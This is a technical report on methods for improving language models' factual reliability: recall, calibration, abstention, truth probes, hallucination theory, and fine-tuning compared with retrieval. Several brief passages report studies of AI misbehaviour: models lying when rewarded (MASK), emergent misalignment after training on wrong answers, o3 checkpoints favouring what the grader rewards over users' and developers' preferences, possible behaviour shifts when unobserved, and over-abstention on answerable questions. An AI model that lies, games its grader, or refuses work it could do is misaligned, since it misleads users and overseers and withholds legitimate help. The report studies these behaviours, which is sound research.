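# Domain-General and Domain-Specific Methods for Making Language Models Factually Reliable

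## What factual reliability consists of, and how the methods differ

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, and the knowledge it retains is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of its answers to factual questions are false, and these usually read as fluently as the true ones. Factual reliability is the degree to which people can depend on a model's factual statements.

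Developers try to improve factual reliability in two broad ways. They can supply data on a single subject, for example by training the model further on medical text or by fetching passages from a medical library and placing them in the prompt. Or they can develop something not tied to one subject, such as a readiness to say "I don't know", a routine for checking answers, or a measurement of the model's internal activity that separates right answers from wrong ones. The general approach appeals mostly for economic reasons, since a law firm could use an improvement that a hospital had paid for. Whether an improvement carries over from one subject to another depends on why the model states falsehoods.

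### Having the fact, telling whether one has it, and acting on that

A model handles a factual question well if it has the fact, can detect whether it has it, and answers or abstains accordingly. Each of these can fail while the others hold.

A language model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the text that originally preceded it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions (what did this band do, and which band did this). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a model ranked the correct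 answer above every incorrect candidate but failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. The distinction matters for transfer between subjects, because supplying a missing fact helps with little beyond that fact, whereas a better way of recalling stored facts might help in any subject. Testing on Wikipedia probably inflates the encoding figures, because developers rely on it heavily for training text, and models may well encode a smaller share of specialist facts.

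A model's confidence can indicate whether it knows a fact, and researchers evaluate that confidence in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is discrimination, the extent to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers have confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

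Calibration, by contrast, is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the standard summary measure, expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident on 50 answers and gets 40 right, and 60% confident on another 50 and gets 20 right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20 and the ECE is 0.15.

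A model can score perfectly on ECE and no better than chance on AUROC. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 0.6 confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5, so nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to discard. The paper argues that most factual gains so far have come from adding facts, and that models remain mediocre at distinguishing facts they have learned from facts they haven't. In the studies it reviews, AUROC on realistic factual questions clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's simulation, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 has to discard 52% of its correct answers to bring errors down to 5%. The loss is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

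Even a good signal does nothing unless the model acts on it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at ten models of modest size just before each began its reply, and compared the score of the likeliest opening for an answer with that of the likeliest opening for an "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. Yet on 27% of the unanswerable questions it still favoured answering. (Their unanswerable questions had no definite answer or lacked a needed document, which is not quite the same as a question whose answer the model never learned.)

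Models can also err by abstaining too much. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions. It got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it was allowed to abstain and prompted to be cautious, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Per hundred questions, it gave 23 fewer wrong answers but also 34 fewer correct ones. Its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of the same kind of question, which suggests that the problem was more in how the model used its confidence than in the confidence itself.

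Factual reliability is different from honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods. A model that repeats an out-of-date tax rule because it has learned no other is honest but unreliable. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately by asking each model a question neutrally, to establish what it believed, and then asking again in a situation that rewarded lying. Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accurate beliefs (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60), so a method that makes models more accurate does not necessarily make them more honest. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) counts self-knowledge, the ability to recognise what one does and does not know,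 as part of honesty. This report counts it as part of reliability and uses "honesty" only to mean saying what one believes.

### One hundred questions

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 medical questions right and 36 wrong, and abstains on 4. One team fine-tunes it on medical material and adds 20 of the missing facts. Another team trains it to abstain when unsure, without changing what it knows.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
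|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 36 | 4 | 36/40 = 90% | 24 |
| After fine-tuning | 80 | 18 | 2 | 18/20 = 90% | 62 |
| After abstention training | 55 | 10 | 35 | 10/45 = 22% | 45 |

The example uses the hallucination rate from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, among those it did not get right. The paper also counts partially correct answers, which the example leaves out. Its Omniscience Index is based on the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers, per hundred questions.

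Fine-tuning halves the number of false statements but leaves the hallucination rate unchanged. The model has fewer gaps in its knowledge, but it still guesses at nine out of ten of them. Abstention training adds no knowledge and loses five correct answers, but the model now guesses at fewer than a quarter of its gaps. Which result is better depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, fine-tuning scores 62 and abstention training scores 45. If a wrong answer subtracts *k* points instead, the scores are 80 − 18*k* and 55 − 10*k*, which are equal at *k* = 3.125. Above that, abstention training scores higher. In a hospital, where a wrong dose may do far more harm than a missing one, the abstaining model could easily be the better choice.

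Now give all three versions 100 questions on contract law, and suppose the original model again scores 60, 36 and 4. The 20 medical facts are no help with these questions, so the fine-tuned model should stay at 24. The abstention-trained model might reach 45, because recognizing that it doesn't know an answer and declining to guess need not depend on medicine. But training could instead have taught it to hesitate at drug names, or to abstain so freely that it refuses legal questions it could have answered. Experimental results are mixed. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports an abstention policy that seems to work beyond the domains it was trained on, while *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which trained models on questions about dates and periods, found the ability hard to transfer to other domains.

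### What each method needs from a new domain

A practical way to sort the methods is by what a team must collect before applying one to a subject where it has not been used.

Some methods, such as fine-tuning on a subject's texts and curated retrieval, need documents. In curated retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in a chosen collection and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. A collection of clinical guidelines doesn't help with contract law, so a law firm has to assemble its own. Open web search works the same way but covers almost every subject without preparation. Retrieval can therefore be domain-specific or domain-general, depending on what the program searches. Yona and colleagues point out that search removes the need to store every fact, but the model still needs the general ability to judge when to look something up and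 whether to trust a page that contradicts it.

Other methods need labelled answers, which are questions from the new subject with a verdict on each response. These methods include fine-tuning on questions and answers, and abstention training when a team repeats it for each subject. Abstention labels are awkward to reuse because they depend on the model as well as the subject. "I don't know" is the right training target only while the model does not know the answer.

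Probes also start from labelled answers. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, each list has 3,584 entries. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) built theirs in the usual way in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had the model answer questions, used a second model to mark each answer right or wrong, and recorded the activations *h* at the end of each answer. They then fitted weights θ, one for each entry, and a constant *b*, so that the sum θ·*h* + *b* was high for right answers and low for wrong ones. A logistic function turns this sum into a probability that the answer is right, so a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 1.4 gives about 0.80. The weights θ define a direction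 in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction when the labels concern truth.

A third kind of method has a general part but needs a few labelled examples to adjust it to each new subject. The most common example is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 labelled questions to find that constant for GPT-4o and got 4.1, suggesting that the raw scores were far too confident. For a simple right-or-wrong score, the division changes the stated confidence but not the order of the answers, so it can improve calibration but does not affect discrimination. Similarly, *You Only Pass Once* (2026) found that a probe's abstention score transferred to other datasets better than its built-in cut-off did. After training on one source, the probe abstained on 26.9% of the questions it should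 have answered in an unfamiliar benchmark; adding a second training source reduced this to 9.9%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) similarly found that models trained to predict which questions they could answer did so to some extent in new domains, but with worse calibration.

Finally, some methods need no documents or labels from the new subject. In the simplest form of self-verification, a program sends the model the same question ten times and accepts an answer that comes back nine times. This cannot catch an error the model repeats consistently. A probe or an abstention habit also belongs in this group if it works unchanged in the new subject. If it does not, the team has to collect labels again. Classifying these methods therefore depends partly on experimental results, and a claim that a method is general is not enough.

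### How to measure what survives

An in-domain test uses the same kind of data as the training, and an out-of-domain test uses a different kind. Researchers choose where to draw the line, and their choices vary. One study treats biology and arithmetic as separate domains. *When Silence Is Golden* includes an "out-distribution" test in which a model is trained on the hard version of a question set and tested on the easy version. Success on that test is little evidence that a model trained on medicine would do well on law.

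The retained share is a method's gain outside its training domain divided by its gain inside it. In the example, abstention training raised the score, right minus wrong, by 21 points in medicine. If it raised the legal score from 24 to 38, a gain of 14, the retained share would be 67%. For AUROC, gains are measured from chance, which is 0.50, so a probe that scores 0.90 in its training domain and 0.70 outside it keeps 0.20 of 0.40, or half. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) gives a real case, using correlation instead of AUROC. Probes trained on Wikipedia text to read a signal of output quality kept 45–75% of that signal on general web text. The signal was weak even on Wikipedia. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.255 there and 0.191 on web text.

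A retained share is useful only alongside the two gains used to compute it, because the ratio can mislead when the gain in the training domain is small. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and computed a similar ratio from percentage gains. One fine-tuned model scored 741.5% on other reasoning tasks, but its mathematics average had risen only from 27.7 to 32.3, and nearly all of its gain elsewhere came from a single planning benchmark. A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, scored only 79.6%, even though it did better on three of the four other benchmarks. Its mathematics average had risen to 53.8, which made the divisor much larger. The ratio can also be negative. On tasks that needed little reasoning, the 741.5% model scored −250.2% because training had made its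 performance worse.

Some papers instead divide by the gain from training directly on the target data. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Entity Matching* (2024), which studies the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, finds that small models transferred between related datasets achieved 59% of that gain on average. This figure measures how much a team would lose by not collecting its own data, but not how much of the original benefit carried over. The two can differ greatly. For most of the Wikipedia probes above, training directly on web text produced no useful signal.

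### Three meanings of "unified"

If general methods transfer across domains, a natural explanation is that truthfulness is a single property that a model learns once and applies everywhere. This claim may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

They may mean that a single internal signal marks truth in every domain. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses the two standard checks: it applies a probe trained on one task to another and measures the AUROC, and it compares the angle between the directions found for different tasks. If such a signal exists, a monitor could watch one direction for all subjects, but its existence would not show that the model uses it when writing.

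Or they may mean a single disposition, so that training in one domain changes behaviour in the rest. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn from their training text to imitate a type of truthful writer, and that a little more training can make them imitate that type more often. They fine-tuned a small model on true answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions, and its truthful answers to factually unrelated questions of the same sort rose from 39% to 74%. On a second set of misconceptions, the rise was only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error. The effects of training on false answers may also spread. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of eight subjects, from law to car maintenance, led to bad behaviour well outside that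 subject. The amount of spread varies. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that how often a trained behaviour appears in one domain predicts how often it appears in another, with a different linear relationship for each pair of domains. A model could have such a disposition without any single truth signal, if it had merely picked up a cautious style.

The most ambitious claim is that both exist and that the signal drives the behaviour. Testing it requires changing the signal and observing what the model does. Researchers change the signal by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations. There is good evidence of such a link for confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B abstained 66.5% of the time when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence, though they showed this within only one set of questions.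 The evidence for truth is less clear. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports one direction that separated true from false in every domain tested, and others that worked in only one domain. Steering a model along most of the domain-specific directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, but steering it along the general direction slightly weakened that preference.

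## What theory predicts about transfer

Theory gives a fairly strong reason to expect that facts supplied in one subject will not help in another. It gives weaker reasons to expect abstention and internal truth signals to transfer between subjects. The arguments all rely on simplified accounts of how models learn, so they are most useful for suggesting where to look when a method fails to transfer.

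### Facts that follow no pattern

Pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a base model which imitates text well should state falsehoods at a predictable minimum rate, even if everything in its training text is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

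The newer proof relates writing a statement to the easier task of judging one. Take a test set in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. A model can act as the judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model writes a falsehood, err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the test set it misjudges, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration.

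The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply that the model will sometimes write falsehoods. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects true statements, the model gives each of them very little probability. But a calibrated model gives its low-probability statements the same total probability they have in real text. When errors vastly outnumber true statements, the true ones can account for only a little of that total, so the rest must go to falsehoods.

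Calibration has a narrower meaning here than in ECE. For the statements that the model rates above the threshold, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training text. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise training could reduce the model's loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

Judging is hardest when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 100 times, and 20 of those mentions are of people whose birthdays appear only once. A statistical estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses this 20% as the probability that the next mention will be of someone new. A base model trained on this text can only guess a new person's birthday from 365 possible days, so it should get roughly 20% or more of birthday questions wrong.

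The exact bound subtracts some error terms. If *sr* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears only once, then with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers. With *sr* at 20% and perfect calibration, the bound sets a minimum error rate of about 18% for 100 million training examples and 8% for one million, but no minimum for 10,000. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about *sr*, so the 20% estimate is nearly tight when the data set is large.

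The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and that there is only one way to write it. It also assumes that the training data contains no errors and that questions come up as often in the test as in that data. Independence matters most for transfer, because if the answers are independent, learning a thousand of them reveals nothing about the next one, even in the same subject. Fine-tuning and retrieval can therefore correct a model's answers about arbitrary facts only when they supply those facts.

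Facts in real subjects are less arbitrary than birthdays. Someone who knows that drugs with names ending in "-pril" usually belong to one class of blood-pressure medicine can guess what an unfamiliar "-pril" drug does. The original 2023 proof also relies on facts being arbitrary. According to *Innovation* (2026), it assumes that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true, although a weaker version lets these probabilities vary by a limited factor. The theory therefore predicts no transfer for the arbitrary part of a subject, but doesn't determine how large that part is.

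Some errors come from a missing skill. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one. Kalai and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, since the answer follows from the question. The same method works for any word, so this kind of improvement should transfer widely.

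A more serious limit is that the bound covers only calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, but it imitates text badly and its δ is large. Post-training can also move a model away from calibration, so the bound does not make hallucination inevitable in the assistants people use. A calibrated base model with an error rate on arbitrary facts well below the singleton rate would contradict the theory. Lower error on arbitrary legal facts after medical fine-tuning would also be hard to explain, unless the model had begun to abstain more.

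### A threshold that works in any subject

Imitating text may explain why base models guess, but Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the guessing that persists after post-training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. These cover subjects including science, mathematics and programming, so developers who optimise for them reward guessing in many subjects at once.

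Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining scores 0. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and the model should abstain. The conversion also works in reverse. In the earlier example of 100 medical questions, abstention training became the better choice once a wrong answer cost 3.125 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 76%.

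This rule does not refer to any particular subject, such as medicine or law, so a model that has learned to compare its confidence with a threshold could apply the same comparison to contracts. This is the best theoretical reason to expect abstention to transfer. A reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, does not refer to a subject either. The appropriate threshold will differ between subjects, but a prompt can state it. Kalai and colleagues argue that a single model could then be best at every threshold.

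But the comparison is only as reliable as the model's confidence. Suppose that when the model is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time in medicine but only 60% of the time in law. With a threshold of 0.75, it will answer these questions in both subjects. Each medical answer gains 0.2 points on average, while each legal answer loses 0.6. In law, the model has applied the rule correctly but would have scored higher by abstaining on all of these questions.

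The argument is also about which behavior scores best, and a model may learn a different one. If every hard question in training is about rare drugs, a model that hesitates at drug names may score nearly as well as one that follows the general rule.

Tests in the new subject should therefore measure confidence and abstention separately. If an abstention-trained model fails in law and the AUROC of its confidence is also poor there, the failure doesn't refute the threshold argument, because one of the argument's conditions was not met. If the model's confidence in law is well calibrated and separates right answers from wrong ones, but it still abstains in the wrong places, then it did not learn the general rule, and I would count only this result as evidence against transfer of the rule.

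### How a single truth signal could form

A threshold needs an internal measure of whether a statement is likely to be right, and developers don't program one into a language model. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a truth signal can form because it helps to predict text. If true statements tend to appear near true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model that detects a false statement can better predict what follows.

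They tested the idea on a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each training example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". In a fraction ρ of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. The examples aren't labeled as correct or random, but the model can use the first pair to predict whether the second will be correct. It should give "Rome" a high probability after "France, Paris, Italy", but spread the probability over many attributes after "France, Cairo, Italy".

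The mechanism in the simplest version works by cancellation:

1. The model memorises which attribute belongs to each subject.
2. When it reads "France", it adds a component for the stored answer, "Paris", and subtracts one for "France".
3. When it reads an attribute, it does the reverse. "Paris" adds a component for "France" and subtracts one for "Paris", so a true pair largely cancels out. "Cairo" adds "Egypt" and subtracts "Cairo", so a false pair leaves all four components behind.
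4. A normalisation step divides the whole activation vector by its length. The vector is shorter after a true pair, so the division leaves the prediction for the next attribute relatively strong. After a false pair it weakens that prediction.

If all the components have size 1, the squared length of this part of the vector is 0 for a true pair and 4 for a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, a linear classifier can separate true from false only after the normalisation step.

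In a version that learned all its parameters, with 512 subjects and 1% of examples false, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training. The truth signal appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, when the model also became less confident in its stored answers after a false pair. The signal still emerged when only 0.1% of the examples were false, but not when none were.

The evidence that real text has the required structure is thinner. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which events were labelled as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the labelled events were labelled false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. However, these labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that nobody resigned can therefore count as a "false" event,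 so such events can cluster in an article that contains no false statements. The behaviour of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, is more relevant. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, the model assigned the correct answer in the next sentence less than a quarter of the probability it assigned after two true sentences.

The experiments never combined different kinds of fact, which is their main limitation as evidence about transfer. The four-part examples contain a single relation between subject and attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on ordinary sentences about relations such as where a person works. They again found nearly perfect separation of true from false, but they trained each model on only one relation and left generalisation between relations to future work. A model that learned many relations might develop one signal for all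 of them or a separate one for each.

The hypothesis suggests that if a false birthplace makes a false employer more likely later in the same document, a model would benefit from learning one signal that helps predict both. Medical and legal claims share fewer documents, so a shared signal should be less useful for them. Truth probes should therefore transfer best between subjects that often appear together. Co-occurrence would probably not be the explanation if probes transferred equally well no matter how often subjects appeared together, or if a truth signal emerged in a model trained on data where the truth of one statement didn't help predict the truth of the next. Ravfogel and colleagues think co-occurrence is unlikely to be the only route to a truth signal.

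Even a shared signal of this kind would miss some errors. It compares a statement with what the model has stored, and in the four-part examples "true" means the attribute that usually accompanies a subject. A popular misconception could therefore register as true. If the model never stored a fact, the signal has nothing to compare the statement with, so it helps little with the arbitrary facts that cause errors.

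### Why varied training should favour general strategies

Whether a model learns a general rule or a collection of subject-specific tricks may depend on how varied its training is. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Traits that tend to accompany high scores therefore become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, for this process. In the equation's simplest form, the average level of a trait rises in proportion to its covariance with the score. The paper's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in real training runs.

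*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments (the tasks or settings in which a model trains).

Training on more subjects might favour general habits over subject-specific tricks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training strengthens a behaviour in proportion to how often it appears multiplied by how much better than average it scores. Suppose a team trains a model on 1,000 batches. At the start, the model uses a subject-specific trick in 20% of its attempts and a general habit, such as checking its confidence, in 1%. Both improve the score equally. If all the batches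 are medical, the trick initially grows 20 times as fast as the habit. If the batches are split evenly over 20 subjects, each subject's trick is trained on only 50 batches, while the general habit is still trained on all 1,000. The two then grow at the same rate. With 100 subjects, the general habit grows five times as fast.

The calculation assumes that practising the habit in one subject strengthens it fully in the others. If only half the effect carries over, then with 20 subjects the habit grows about half as fast as the tricks. If none carries over, variety gives the habit no advantage. So the argument assumes some transfer and explains how varied training could amplify it.

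There is some evidence for the growth rule. The Beam report fitted the rule's one constant on a single run, and the resulting predictions of reward gains across 318 runs correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. The evidence that the rule extends to general strategies comes more from toy models. *Physics of RL* simulates competition between local skills and a strategy of reasoning about what earns reward. The rarer that strategy is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, provided it gives better results on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The simulation runs until training converges, so it does not test the prediction for fixed compute, and the post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic.

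One reader of that post objected that its model leaves out the effort of learning a skill. If a general strategy still depends on local knowledge, it may not be worth learning in addition to that knowledge. Another reader suggested that motives tied to a particular context might make the most effective tactics easier to find. The language model's starting habits matter too. Geodesic, a research group, uses a toy model to illustrate a "rich-get-richer" effect in reinforcement learning. A general habit that is rare enough at the start might lose out to more common ones even in quite varied training.

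The bigger problem for factual reliability is that training may reward a strategy that works across subjects but isn't truthful. A model can score better in any graded subject by predicting which answers the grader will reward, or by writing in a cautious tone if cautious answers happen to score well. When the answer key is accurate and errors are penalized, pleasing the grader and abstaining when unsure may produce the same answers. The answers would differ when the grader makes mistakes, or when the model has reason to think that nobody is grading.

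Evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught them that their grader would reward one behavior while their users or developers preferred another. Later versions chose the behavior the grader would reward more often than earlier ones did. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find this effect. Neither study varied the number of subjects covered in training while holding compute fixed, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety.

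A direct test would be to train the same model on one, five and twenty subjects with the same total compute, then measure abstention in a subject absent from all three sets. If abstention there did not improve with the number of subjects, that would count against the argument, at least for abstention. An improvement would be harder to interpret, because a set of twenty subjects is more likely to include one that closely resembles the test subject. Researchers would need to choose training sets that were all about equally similar to the test subject.

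## Fine-tuning and curated retrieval compared within one domain

Domain fine-tuning and curated retrieval both supply facts about one subject, so in theory they should mainly improve accuracy in that subject and do little for others. Controlled studies have produced conflicting results about which method improves accuracy more. Fine-tuning can also worsen the model's performance on other subjects, because it changes weights that the model uses for all of them.

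### Putting facts into the weights

The simpler kind of fine-tuning is continued pretraining. A team collects text on the subject, cuts it into pieces and trains the model to predict each next token. The procedure is the same as in pretraining, but the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) is usually much lower. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) trained three 7-billion-parameter models this way on Wikipedia articles, making up to five passes over the text.

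A fine-tuned model can learn to reproduce a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. For example, training on "The Harrow Falls bridge reopened on 2 August" makes "2 August" more likely after the words that precede it. But it doesn't train the model to recall the bridge from the date, so the model may fail when a user asks which bridge reopened in August.

Fine-tuning on a text works better when the training data also includes paraphrases of it. Ovadia and colleagues tested this with four-option questions about events in the United States that happened after the models' original training data ended. Mistral 7B answered 48.1% correctly before fine-tuning, 50.4% after fine-tuning on the original passages, and 58.8% when the data also included ten GPT-4 paraphrases of each passage. Llama 2 7B fell from 35.3% to 21.9% with the original passages alone, which is below the 25% expected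 from guessing, and reached 39.2% with the paraphrases added. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases in all three models tested.

The other kind of fine-tuning uses questions and answers. In *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) started from two technical manuals newer than the model they wanted to train. A larger model read the manuals in sections and wrote question-answer pairs about each section, producing 5,122 pairs for one manual and 33,570 for the other. The training pairs still covered only 84% and 82% of the manuals' text. A model that sees just one answer to each question may memorise its wording instead of the fact. The larger model therefore wrote up to five versions of each answer, which also raised coverage to 94% and 92%.

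### Putting passages into the prompt

Curated retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a question arrives, the system searches a curated collection for relevant text and adds what it finds to the prompt, and each step can fail in a different way. The settings below come from *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026).

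1. **Chunking.** A program cuts the collection into chunks of 512 tokens, each sharing 50 tokens with the next. A cut in the wrong place can separate a dose from the drug it belongs to, and the overlap makes this less likely.
2. **Embedding.** A second model turns each chunk into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same for the question, here combined with its four answer options. A chunk on the right topic may still lack the answer, and the three wrong options can attract chunks about the wrong diseases.
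3. **Ranking.** The program drops chunks that are too far from the question, scores the rest on vector similarity (60%) and shared words (40%), and keeps the top three. A strict cut-off can leave nothing, while a loose one lets in noise. Ovadia and colleagues tried between one and five chunks and found no number that worked best across models and subjects.
4. **Prompting.** The program places the chunks before the question and tells the model that they may not be relevant. The model can still ignore a good passage or follow a bad one.

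### A two-by-two test on medical exam questions

Buskila compared Gemma 3 4B, a small general model, with MedGemma 4B, a version adapted to medicine, and ran each with and without retrieval. The test was MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question three times, and the majority answer counted. The retrieval collection, which stood in for a textbook, consisted of the answer explanations from MedMCQA, a different set of medical exam questions, without the questions.

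| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (general) | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Without retrieval, the medical model was 6.8 points more accurate than the general one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). Retrieval raised the general model's accuracy by 0.9 points (p = 0.56) and lowered the medical model's by 1.9 points (p = 0.16), but either change could easily be noise.

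Many individual answers changed with retrieval, even though the average differences were small. Gemma correctly answered 156 questions that it had missed without retrieval, but missed 145 that it had answered correctly without it. For MedGemma, the figures were 124 and 148. Random variation explains little of this, because each set-up gave the same answer on more than 99% of repeats. Slight differences in the wording of the prompts may explain some of it. Most likely, though, the retrieved passages misled the models about as often as they helped.

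Buskila suggests four possible reasons. Exam questions often require reasoning from symptoms to a diagnosis, and a retrieved passage may not make that reasoning easier. The explanations cover a lot of medicine but are not authoritative. A 4B model may struggle to use three passages while solving a problem. And the passages may mostly repeat what MedGemma learned in training. The experiment can't show which of these reasons are correct. About 96% of the retrieval prompts contained at least one passage, but that figure doesn't measure how often a passage contained the information needed to answer the question.

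The comparison also held model size fixed but did not equalize the effort put into each method. MedGemma had extensive medical training, whereas the retrieval system used one improvised collection and one embedding model. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may not gain the same 6.8 points.

### Why an older study found the opposite

Ovadia and colleagues compared retrieval with fine-tuning by continued pretraining on five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark: anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory. They tested three models on each subject, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Retrieval alone beat fine-tuning alone in 28 of the 30 comparisons. On average, retrieval added about 6 points and fine-tuning about 1.5.

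The 6-point figure somewhat overstates the benefit of retrieval, because the retrieval scores appear to be the best results from trying several numbers of passages. On anatomy questions without worked examples, Mistral 7B scored 55.6% without retrieval, 61.5% with one passage and 68.1% with two. A team that could not try every setting on the test questions would probably gain less.

Retrieval's advantage over fine-tuning was much larger on the recent events. Retrieval added 39 points for Mistral, 42 for Orca 2 and 23 for Llama 2, while fine-tuning on the reworded passages added 11, 11 and 4.

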